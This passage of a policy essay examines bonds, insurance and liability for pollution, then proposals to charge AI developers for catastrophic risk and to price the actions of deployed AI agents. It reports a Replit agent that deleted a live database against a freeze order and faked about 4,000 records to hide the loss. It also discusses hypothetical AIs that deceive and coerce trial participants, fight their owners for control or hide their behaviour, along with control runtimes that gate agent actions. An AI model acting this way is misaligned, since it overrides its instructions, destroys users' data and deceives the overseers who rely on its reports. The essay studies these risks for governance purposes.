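The smallest producers were much more likely to leave, while the largest were hardly affected. Orphan wells became rarer in all five size groups, but the changes in the two largest groups could be due to chance. Across the industry, departing producers left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Boomhower estimates very roughly 120,000 dollars of damage per orphan well, mostly from the danger to drinking water. By that estimate, 13 fewer wells a month would avoid about 19 million dollars of damage a year.

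Small producers also shrank. Among the smallest 80 percent, most of which earned less than about $1 million a year, output fell by about 5 percent once they needed a bond. Renewing a license in other years had no measurable effect. Among the smallest 60 percent, the share of leases that changed hands rose from the usual 9.0 percent a year to 15.6 percent. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, and some high-cost production stopped altogether.

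Pollution fell too. Violations of water-protection and well-plugging rules dropped by about a third per lease among the smallest 80 percent of producers, while large producers showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. The drop was 51 percent when compared with Louisiana, which had no such new rule. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts with individual companies, so the drop in blowouts may not have followed the same pattern by company size.

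The Louisiana comparison makes it unlikely that a national change, such as a shift in oil prices, explains the results, but it can't separate the effect of the bonds from the effects of other parts of the same Texas law. Boomhower measures violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before the first producer needed a bond. Producers may have been preparing for the requirement, since insurers look at a company's safety record when they set its premium. But the bill that House Research Organization analyzed also raised several fees and required the regulator to write penalty guidelines, which could have made producers more careful.

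Much of the improvement came from small producers leaving or shrinking, and it is unclear how much came from greater care by those that stayed. Society gains when a producer whose wells do more harm than good leaves. But a surety must cover its own costs as well as its expected losses, so its fee can also drive out a small producer whose business is worth its risk.

The Texas rule both made producers pay something immediately and made it harder for them to escape cleanup costs by going bankrupt. If delay had been the main problem, large producers should have responded too, since they also discount the future. They barely changed, which suggests that bankruptcy mattered more. The evidence is weak, though, because most financially responsible producers already had bonds, and the fee on a $250,000 bond matters little to a company with hundreds of wells. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers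 would need to compare companies that are all certain to pay the same amount, some immediately and others years later.

### Fines, inspections and insurance

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, argue that neither fining companies after an accident nor requiring safety measures beforehand works well for fuel tanks. A small company can escape a large fine by declaring bankruptcy, and it can ignore a safety rule because regulators don't have enough staff to monitor every company. If insurance is compulsory, a regulator only has to check that the company has a policy, and the insurer has a financial reason to check the tanks.

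Inspection figures from the 1990s support the point about staff. Indiana had six full-time field inspectors and inspected 10 to 20 percent of its tanks each year. But according to the other tank study, more than 90 percent of active tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana had the leak detection equipment that federal law required. Rules may therefore work reasonably well for equipment an inspector can see, but less well for routine maintenance. Some insurers encouraged owners to hire particular maintenance companies. Michigan's insured tanks were also subject to federal safety rules, so the leak figures show the effect of adding insurance to regulation, not the effect of insurance alone.

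Insurers could price these dangers because they understood them. Inspectors could verify a tank's age and material, corrosion was a familiar process, and both industries had years of records on accidents and abandoned sites. Even so, private insurance for fuel tanks was scarce and expensive in the 1980s, so gas stations pressed the states to create their funds. An insurer covering AI agents would have far less experience with the risks.

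### Bonds that are too small

According to The Hamilton Project, a policy research group, the federal Bureau of Land Management has required bonds from gas producers on public land since the 1920s. In theory, a producer drills carefully and cleans up to get its bond back, but this works only if the bond is large enough. The minimum bonds for federal land, set in the 1950s and 1960, did not change until 2024, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025). In 2019, government auditors found that bonds averaged $2,122 per well, while cleanup averaged $71,000 per well site. At those averages, a producer that abandoned a well would lose its bond but still save almost $69,000.

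In June 2024 the federal government raised the minimum bond for a single lease from 10,000 to 150,000 dollars, and the minimum covering all of a producer's leases in one state from 25,000 to 500,000. The statewide minimum still applied in July 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). At 71,000 dollars a well, it covers the cost of cleaning up seven wells. If a producer abandoned 100 wells in one state, cleanup would cost 7.1 million dollars and the bond would cover 500,000 of it, unless officials had required a larger bond because of past violations or unusually high costs.

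The Texas bonds had the same weakness. Under the amounts set in 2001, a producer with 100 wells could buy another 900 without increasing its bond. Old wells also tend to end up with companies that can't afford to plug them. Oil & Gas Watch, a news site, describes how large companies sell wells to smaller ones as production falls until, after three or four sales, the wells belong to someone who never meant to plug them. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas had more than 150,000 inactive wells, nearly 8,900 of which had no established owner because the company was bankrupt or no longer existed. Louisiana's latest count was 6,598 orphan wells, up from 4,800 in 2024 and 2,800 in 2013.

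Producers reply that the bonds were never supposed to cover the full cost of cleanup. TIPRO (2023), an association of Texas producers, says that the state's cleanup fund has more than 20 revenue sources and that most of the money comes from fees and taxes on the industry. If so, taxpayers may lose less than the small bonds suggest. But a fee on each barrel of oil has the same flaw as Michigan's flat fee on tanks, because a producer pays the same whether or not it plugs its wells.

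Small producers may struggle to get larger bonds. A surety that pays a claim expects its client to repay it, so it has reason to ask for collateral from a client that might fail. But the companies most likely to abandon their wells have the least collateral to offer. In Texas, supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen the bonding rule said that bonds had become too expensive for many small producers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The bill would have let producers with good environmental records pay a small yearly fee instead. Opponents objected that the fee could be less than $1,000, which wouldn't cover a quarter of the cost of plugging one well (House Research Organization).

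Small producers in Wyoming made a similar complaint about the federal increase. One of them, M&K, said tying up its cash in bonds would leave it with less money to plug wells, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025). Wyoming has since created a state-backed bonding pool for its independent producers, which Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026) describes as the first in the country. The pool could give producers much the same incentives as a private surety if they pay according to their safety records and the condition of their wells, but if they all pay the same rate, it would be the kind of fund that Michigan closed.

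## Proposals to charge AI developers for catastrophic risk

Insurance and bonds work only for losses that somebody can pay, and AI might cause some harms so large that nobody could collect damages afterwards. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of human extinction, disasters that leave no working courts, and disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust its insurance. He understands that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which would cover roughly 1,000 deaths if each life is valued at about $10 million, as American agencies do. For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

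Weil imagines a developer with a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths are a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm is $80 billion, which exceeds the expected gain of $50 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so it treats the risk as an expected loss of only $1 million.

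### Suing over near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk through lawsuits over smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. He begins with strict liability because he expects negligence to be hard to prove. A victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Courts also judge negligence fairly narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether his trip was worth the danger. They would also be unlikely to ask whether a developer should have released its model at all.

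American law applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of some AI systems the same way. He considers this a modest extension of existing law, but doesn't expect judges to make it unless somebody persuades them that AI is unusually dangerous.

Strict liability alone would still charge the developer only for harm it can pay for, so Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. In his main example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a dangerous drug can't find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its faults this way, because the system might have hidden them until it could do far more damage.

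The punitive damages also depend on whether preventing the small harm would make the catastrophe less likely. Stopping a system from deceiving people would probably reduce both risks, while fixing a billing error might reduce only the risk of the small harm. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems.

### How large the award must be

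Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*. A victim's punitive damages, S, are:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. C_P is this victim's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total expected harm that victims could collect for. E_P measures how much precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, E_P is 1. If those precautions cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

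Suppose a deployment has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so N is $500 million. It also has a 10 percent chance of causing a warning accident in which 200 people lose $100,000 each. The accident would cause $20 million in harm, so C_T is $2 million. If E_P and E_A are equal, each victim receives $25 million in punitive damages, for a total of $5 billion. A 10 percent chance of paying $5 billion costs the developer $500 million on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

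The award has to be ten times the expected harm because nine out of ten such deployments never lead to a lawsuit. Weil's post defines C_T as expected harm but later describes estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. If C_T meant actual harm, the award would be only $500 million and its expected cost $50 million, a tenth of the correct amount.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) has the same problem. In its example, 100 people in the clinical trial lose $100,000 each, and the system had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, so Weil awards each victim $20 million, for a total of $2 billion. The developer's expected payment equals the expected harm only if the accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a 10 percent chance of happening, the awards would have to total $20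 billion.

The last part of the formula shifts punitive damages between accidents without changing the expected total. Suppose the 10 percent chance consists of a 5 percent chance of an accident involving deception, with an E_P of 1, and a 5 percent chance of an equally costly billing error, with an E_P of 0.2. The average E_P is 0.6, so punitive damages would be about $8.3 billion for the accident involving deception and about $1.7 billion for the billing error. The developer still expects to pay $500 million, but most of that depends on whether it prevents deception.

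### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested charging for near misses before Weil, in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, changes its goals, escapes its owners' control and kills everybody. This requires so many things to go wrong that Hanson expects many more cases in which only some of them do. He would apply strict liability and compulsory insurance to these cases, with damages of:

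D = (M + H) × F^N

Here H is the harm to the victims, and legislators choose M and F. Unlike Weil's N, N here counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked on a wide range of tasks, deceived people deliberately, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

If M is $5 million and F is 3, a $20 million accident that met three of the conditions would cost the developer $675 million. A fourth condition would raise this to about $2 billion, and all eight to $164 billion. Hanson intends the policy to be acceptable to people who disagree about the probability of disaster, since it would cost developers little if near misses turned out to be rare.

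Weil, who discussed the formula with Hanson, finds it fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight, and a system may meet some of them only partly. He also doubts that it would limit the discretion of judges and juries as much as Hanson hopes. A legislature that chose F would still be guessing at the risk. In the example with three conditions, F would have to be almost 6 for the damages to reach $5 billion.

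A response on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, proposes requiring the most ambitious AI companies to insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought Hanson's rule would amount to a near-total ban on developing human-level AI, but later saw it as a modest improvement on a ban or a pause.

### Trout's fee in advance

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes collecting the $500 million at the start. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, and in return the government would take over the developer's liability for an uninsurable disaster. The government couldn't pay for human extinction either, so the part of the fee covering that risk would be a tax. Trout says the whole program can also be viewed as a corrective tax.

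The table shows what a developer would pay in the example under Weil's punitive damages and under Trout's fee, assuming the developer has the money and remains liable for ordinary damages.

| What happens | Weil | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | $0 | $500 million |
| A warning accident | $5 billion, plus $20 million in ordinary damages | $500 million, plus $20 million in ordinary damages |
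| A catastrophe without a warning accident | Nothing that anyone could collect, or whatever assets remain | $500 million |

Under Weil's proposal, developers would pay punitive damages after a near miss rather than after a catastrophe, but the near miss may still come years after the act that created the risk. If the judgment came five years after deployment, a developer that discounts at 12 percent would value the expected $500 million at only $284 million when it deployed the system. Punitive damages also wouldn't charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe that happens without an earlier warning accident.

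Weil's insurance requirement brings the payment forward. Leaving aside interest and the insurer's own costs, the premium for a 10 percent chance of paying $5.02 billion would be $502 million, almost the same as Trout's fee. Weil says this would make developers face the cost as soon as they deploy. But the insurer would need $5 billion available for one fairly small accident, and it would base the premium on what it expects juries to award. If it expected juries to underestimate the danger, the premium would be too low as well. Several states, including New York and California, also don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislators would have to make an exception.

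Trout criticizes the fees that nuclear plants pay for government indemnity because they depend on the plant's power output, so an operator can't reduce them by taking more care. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This fee would have the same flaw unless the individual fees he mentions also reflected each developer's precautions. Because the fee is due for training, it also can't depend on how cautiously the developer later deploys the model.

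### Who sets the probability

Trout wants a government agency to estimate how bad each disaster would be, and experts to estimate how likely it is. Most of the experts would be independent, but the developers would take part too, because they know things about their models that outsiders don't. To encourage honest answers, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and earns more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predicted that 15 percent of them would choose "1 in 1,000" but 30 percent did, those who chose it would earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it do, so an expert who thinks most of the others are honest does best by being honest too.

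A developer facing a $500 million fee could save far more by understating the risk than it would lose in survey bonuses. Trout suggests either making the bonuses much larger or calculating each developer's fee without its own answer. Developers could still agree to give low estimates, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, because its honest answer would raise only its competitors' fees. He would also fine developers for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

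Even honest answers to the survey could all be wrong, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth put it at 25 percent or more. Those figures are for AI in general, but a fee or an award requires a probability for one system, for which there is even less evidence. If one expert puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 200 and another at 1 in 200,000, Trout's fee is either $5 billion or $5 million. If the chance of a warning accident is 10 percent, Weil's award is either $50 billion or $50 million.

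Weil would let juries decide after hearing experts from both sides. He doesn't think they need to be accurate in every case, as long as their errors cancel out on average. That would be enough for a developer that could pay any award, but one that couldn't pay the highest awards in full would pay too little on average. For example, if the right award is $5 billion, but half of juries award $1 billion and the other half $9 billion, a developer with $5 billion would pay an average of only $3 billion.

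Weil also argues that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. This advantage is limited because his definition of N covers only what the developer knew or should have known at the time, so the accident can't by itself raise the probability. It can show evaluators which routes to catastrophe to investigate, and perhaps what the developer overlooked. Weil would have them test whether the system can follow each route, and then how likely it would be to do so. He admits that the total would be a lower bound, since they could miss some routes.

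His strongest reply is that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on some estimate of that risk. A regulator has to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and must also know which precautions work. But a regulator may need a much less precise estimate than someone who has to set the amount of a fee or an award. A $1 million precaution that removed the danger would be worthwhile whether the expected harm was $5 million or $5 billion, so officials could require it without settling the experts' disagreement.

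Some developers may think the risk is close to zero and ignore the threat of a damages award. Weil relies on insurers to be more cautious, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. An insurer's losses are limited too, but in his scheme it would pay after a near miss, when it might still be able to afford the award.

### Preventing the warning but not the catastrophe

Weil points out that a developer that works to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, but does little about the larger danger, reduces its expected punitive damages only if it eliminates compensable accidents altogether. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of the warning accident from 10 to 5 percent but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. C_T then falls by half, so the award in each remaining accident doubles to $10 billion and the expected payment stays at $500 million.

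This defense depends on the developer being able to pay the larger award. The table shows what happens if the developer and its insurer have $10 billion between them, leaving aside ordinary damages.

| Chance of a warning accident | Punitive damages needed | What the developer and insurer expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 10% | $5 billion | $500 million |
| 5% | $10 billion | $500 million |
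| 1% | $50 billion | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $500 billion | $10 million |

Cutting the chance of the accident below 5 percent would therefore save the developer money without making the catastrophe less likely. The developer would also have a strong financial reason to hide any accident that happened. Trout's fee would stay at $500 million in every row, unless the lack of accidents reassured the experts.

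Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that some dangerous systems might give no warning, because a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that punitive damages can deter developers who expect that near misses might happen, even if none do. A system could also give warning by being too shortsighted to hide its behavior, or by trying to take over and failing. But he accepted that if developers are confident a danger will produce no near misses, punitive damages won't deter them and governments will need other policies.

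Weil's scheme also would not cover harm that a company causes by making its competitors less careful. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI might rush to release something dangerous. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for the resulting harm, and suggests that governments may need to regulate open models directly.

### Awards too large to collect

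If the developer and its insurer can pay $10 billion and a warning accident has a 10 percent chance, Weil's award can fully cover at most $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm. That is equivalent to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or a 1 in 80 million chance of extinction. Weil's full paper assumes a much higher limit of $1 trillion, which would still cover only a 1 in 800,000 chance of extinction. A developer with $10 billion could cover ten times as much risk by paying a fee in advance, because an award collected only 10 percent of the time must be ten times the expected harm.

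Weil argues that a developer shouldn't deploy a system if it can't insure itself or raise enough capital. He suggests a licensing agency that would estimate the worst harm a system could do and require that much coverage. For the most dangerous systems, this requirement could amount to a ban, even if the chance of harm was tiny and the benefits were large. He would set the limit of what is insurable low at first and let developers show they can buy more. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would deal with harm up to that amount, and punitive damages would cover only the risk above it.

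Friedman would make other leading AI companies pay whatever the company that caused the harm can't. If a developer with $2 billion owed $5 billion, the others would cover the remaining $3 billion, which would give them a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. He would base their shares on riskiness, estimated from figures such as computation, model size and revenue. But making a model safer without changing its size wouldn't reduce a company's share unless the formula also measured precautions. Payment would still come after the harm, and the industry's combined assets could be too small. Ten companies worth $500 billion each could together cover less than a third of another $16 trillion pandemic.

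### Limits on punitive damages

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could rarely prove. Economists have argued that such damages should instead make up for cases in which an injurer escapes liability. Weil points out that judges haven't adopted this view, even though scholars as prominent as Polinsky and Shavell argued for it decades ago. He thinks state legislatures are more likely to make the change.

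A state law would still have to satisfy the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be valid. The award in Weil's example is 250 times. If a court reduced it to nine times, the developer would pay $180 million, and its expected cost would be $18 million instead of $500 million. Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples. In 1993, the Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm. But in 2007 it held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that would include almost everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe.

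Weil thinks a statute that gave companies warning might meet the Court's concern about fair notice. It wouldn't obviously answer the objection about people outside the lawsuit. Trout considers these legal obstacles a major reason to prefer a fee. He also thinks developers would learn so little from Weil's award about which risks to reduce that they might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety.

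People might also welcome an accident if they received $25 million in damages for a $100,000 loss. Weil has considered putting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety, and Hanson later suggested that much of the money should go to a wider group than the victims. Either proposal would reduce the victims' windfall without reducing what the developer pays.

### Lawsuits, regulation or a tax

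Weil supports corrective taxes in general and used to campaign for a carbon tax, but for AI he prefers liability, for much the same reasons that Shavell prefers it for oil spills. An AI system's danger depends heavily on how its developer built it, and victims can often identify the system that hurt them. A tax on large models would charge careful and careless developers alike. Weil wants liability to act instead as a "misalignment tax" on systems that don't do what their developers intend.

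Weil accepts that a tax might work well if officials could perfectly measure each model's risk before its release, though they could then simply decide which models to allow. His case for liability is most convincing for harm that victims survive and can trace. In the case of extinction, identifying the responsible system would help no one, and his scheme requires an estimate of the same probability as a tax does.

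In 2024, Weil argued for making tort law the centerpiece of AI governance, in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. They had argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly, and that it can't deal adequately with very large harms. Weil replied that regulators can require established safety practices but are poor at making companies look for better ones, whereas liability for all the risk they create would give companies a reason to look. He also rejected their suggestion of following the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of nuclear plants and leaves the public to bear losses above the cap. He argued that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can write a set of rules that would make advanced AI safe, so its developers should bear the largest risks themselves. Trout's program would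 also transfer those risks to the government, but unlike a cap on liability alone, it would charge developers for them first.

The debate has changed little since then. In 2025, *Insuring emerging risks* supported strict liability for some AI harms and mandatory insurance for certain uses, and Friedman proposed spreading the unpaid damages across the industry. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil was still presenting the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in February 2026.

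Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, treat catastrophic risk as a cost that developers impose on everyone else, but consider its probability too speculative to measure easily. For the risks of large models, they suggest taxing profits above an ordinary level, which are easier to observe. They acknowledge that this wouldn't price the danger itself. Suppose a developer has $5 billion of excess profit, taxed at 10 percent, and could spend $50 million to reduce the expected harm from a catastrophe from $500 million to $250 million. An accurate risk charge would fall by $250 million, so the developer would spend the money. Under the profit tax, the developer wouldn't spend it, because the resulting drop in profit would lower its tax by only $5 million.

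Faivre and Cen consider rewarding safer systems by lowering taxes on companies whose models do well on safety tests. They warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without reducing the underlying danger, much as developers under Weil's proposal might prevent only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. A tax on excess profits could at least pay for better tests and inspections. Congress can also pass tax laws by a simple majority, so a tax is easier to enact than most other federal rules on AI.

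As of late 2026, no jurisdiction appears to charge AI developers for catastrophic risk. None of the American measures that Faivre and Cen list does so. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology companies finance a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's legislators have approved a tax tied to data centers' electricity use, but its rate would not depend on how dangerous the model being trained was.

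## Pricing the actions of AI agents in deployment

Many of the mistakes AI agents make are small enough to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent from the company Replit that was told to freeze all changes but deleted a live database and created about 4,000 fake records to cover up the loss. Because software can record what an agent is about to do, a charge for the risk of such a loss could be applied at the time of each action.

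Suppose a bookkeeping firm's agent is about to pay a $5,000 invoice from a client's account. If there is a 2 percent chance that the invoice is fraudulent and the money can't be recovered, the expected harm is $100, so the firm pays a $100 charge. An employee could check the invoice for $20 and catch nine frauds out of ten. That would reduce the charge to $10 and save the firm a net $70. For a $500 invoice, the charge is only $10 without a check, so the check isn't worth its cost. The firm could also restrict the agent to approved suppliers. If that cut the chance of fraud to 0.1 percent, the charge on the $5,000 invoice would be $5.

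To price the risk of a proposed action, the estimator needs information about the action, the agent's permissions, and whose money or data is exposed. The charge can then come out of the deployer's account or a budget the agent has to conserve.

### A toll on each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and calculates a toll for each action. The agent never holds the passwords and can only propose actions. If enough of a fixed budget remains to cover the toll, the software sets that amount aside and issues a permit for that one action. Just before the action, it checks that nothing relevant has changed.

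If the budget is too small, the software substitutes a safer action. It previews edits to existing records instead of making them, and logs deletions instead of carrying them out. It drafts large payments for a person to approve, and a person also decides on any message or commitment to an outsider. Chen's companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), sets out the mathematics behind the tolls.

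This toll differs from a risk charge because it is a cautious upper estimate of the loss instead of the average. The $5,000 invoice has a 2 percent chance of being lost, so if the software allows only a 1 percent chance that the loss will exceed the toll, the toll is the full $5,000. The toll also uses up the agent's remaining authority instead of going to anyone at risk, and the agent doesn't immediately regain that authority if no loss occurs.

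Chen tested the tolls on 360 recorded runs in which language models worked on a database. With a budget of up to 5,500 units, the software blocked every action that carried a toll, and nothing was lost. At 6,250 it allowed some edits, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, just over half of the runs included a destructive action, and the average loss rose to $947. Deleting a table, the worst action in the test, carried a toll of about 6,400, so the 6,500 budget allowed it. A deployer who uses such a budget has to set it quite precisely, or the agent will either be unable to do useful work or be able to do serious damage.

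### Pricing a whole job

An insurer may find it easier to price a job than a single action. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose "trace-economic underwriting" in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. A trace is the record of an agent's messages and tool calls during a job, and underwriting means deciding whether to insure something and at what price. Their method prices the trace together with the customer and the task, because a model that is harmless when reading files for an analyst may be very costly in a finance department.

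Their method gives each action a risk score:

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

Here α measures how irreversible the action is: 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. The other terms measure how much the action affects (β), how uncertain the agent is (γ), when the action comes in the job (δ), and how clearly the records would show that the agent caused a loss (ε). The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and the weights depend on the type of work. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero.

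The risk score for the job, R, is 60 percent of the average action's score plus 40 percent of the average score among the riskiest fifth of actions. The estimated probability of failure is p = σ(6R − 3). The expected insurance claim is then:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

S is the size of the loss if the job fails, D is the deductible the customer pays first, and C is the most the insurer will pay. The customer also bears a share ρ of the rest, and v reduces the claim when it would be hard to prove that the agent was at fault. Finally, the premium is:

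P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

The first part is the expected claim plus a margin, θ. The second is a charge for the money the insurer must hold against bad outcomes. CVaR₉₅ is the average of the worst 5 percent of losses.

In one worked example, an agent repairs code that reads dates and converts the records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. The repair scores 0.081 and the conversion 0.621. The conversion raises the estimated chance of failure from 6 to 23 percent, and it falls to 22.1 percent after a final check. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and a risk charge would equal that amount. The premium is $12,324, nearly twice as much, mostly because it includes a charge for bad outcomes.

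A rule that stopped any job with more than a 15 percent chance of failure would have interrupted the agent just before the conversion. But the example counts only the riskiest action, while the general formula averages the riskiest fifth, here two actions. With the general formula, the chance of failure is about 13 percent, the expected loss is about $3,780, and the rule wouldn't stop the job. The price is still only a rough estimate because it changes this much with one modeling choice.

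### How well the prices worked

Insurers have no public record of settled claims for losses caused by AI agents, so Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 jobs and used 1,000 real traces from coding agents. They estimated the likely size of losses partly from 31 public incidents, most of which didn't involve AI agents. In the simulation, a premium based only on the model was wrong by an average of $17,700 per job, while one based on the trace was wrong by $569. With the model-based premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, and some finance departments paid up to $55,000 too little. Low-risk customers would then stop buying insurance, and the premium for everyone else would rise.

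The simulation is a favorable test of the method, though, because it generates each trace from a hidden probability of failure, adds some noise, and then checks whether the formula can recover the expected loss from the trace. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score ranked the riskier of two traces higher only about 64 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. A trained neural network reached about 68 percent, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer disputing a claim.

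An expert reviewed 300 of the real traces and accepted 295 of the suggested labels. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the expert could already see the labels and accepted the reasoning behind the estimated loss without qualification in only 54 percent of cases. Xu and colleagues say that the review doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

The most useful result may be about when to step in before an agent causes a loss. On the 1,000 real traces, stepping in only when the expected saving exceeded the cost affected 19 percent of jobs and reduced the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent, to about $3,100. Stepping in for every deletion, database change or financial action affected 26 percent of jobs and left that average at about $5,000.

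Charging a premium could not reduce losses in this test because the traces were recordings of agents that faced no premium. The study therefore gives evidence about where to use human review, but not about whether agents behave differently when charged.

The timing of payment matters less here than in the pollution cases. Xu and colleagues set premiums from completed traces, so the final price of a job may not be known until the job ends, but that could be minutes after the risky action. At a discount rate of 12 percent a year, such a delay makes practically no difference. A deployer who knows the formula can also take the price into account before starting the agent.

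The method is limited to agents with a defined role, such as reviewing code or translating documents with fixed permissions. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can't defend a price for a general-purpose agent because the insurer has no comparable jobs to learn from. Even for narrow jobs, premiums covered all the claims and costs in only 24 percent of simulated portfolios when λ was 0.3. Raising λ to 1 increased that share to 80 percent, but fewer customers were willing to buy.

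### Deposits and reputations

A user could ask the agent's provider for a deposit instead of charging for each action or job. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a provider who promises that an email assistant will write only to people on a certain list. The provider deposits money before anybody uses the assistant, and software records what the assistant does. A user who thinks the assistant has broken the promise posts a small bond and files a challenge, and a verifier checks the record. If the challenge succeeds, the user is paid from the deposit.

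The user could collect before the misdirected email causes any harm, because the test is whether the agent broke a rule. But the size of the payout depends on the promise, not on how dangerous the email was. Misdirecting a lunch menu could cost the provider as much as misdirecting a customer's medical records, unless the provider made separate promises about them.

Deposits are much cheaper for agents than for oil wells because most agents' jobs are short. At 12 percent a year, tying up $10,000 for a day costs a provider about $3. If the deposit has to be held for two months because users need that long to discover mistakes, the cost rises to about $190. The provider also needs enough money to cover all the claims that might arrive together. If it promises $1,000 per user, a $10,000 deposit runs out after ten claims, and one faulty update could produce hundreds.

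Other proposals combine deposits with payment for the job. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes an open standard for how a user and an agent's provider handle payments, collateral and claims. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time and lose it if they break a contract, but leaves the details for later work. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) proposes taking part of an agent's stake for malicious or failed work, and possibly barring an agent that loses its whole stake until it deposits more.

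An agent that owns nothing can't provide a deposit. Minghui Xu (2026) suggests in *The Agent Economy* that it could instead stake its reputation, a public score based on its past work. He writes that an agent can't be "fined in any meaningful way", so the penalty for default would be a damaged score. But an agent in his system can create its own identity as soon as it starts running, so whoever controls an agent with a bad score could abandon that identity and start again. The penalty therefore works only if customers refuse to trust newcomers with anything important.

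### Corporations run by agents

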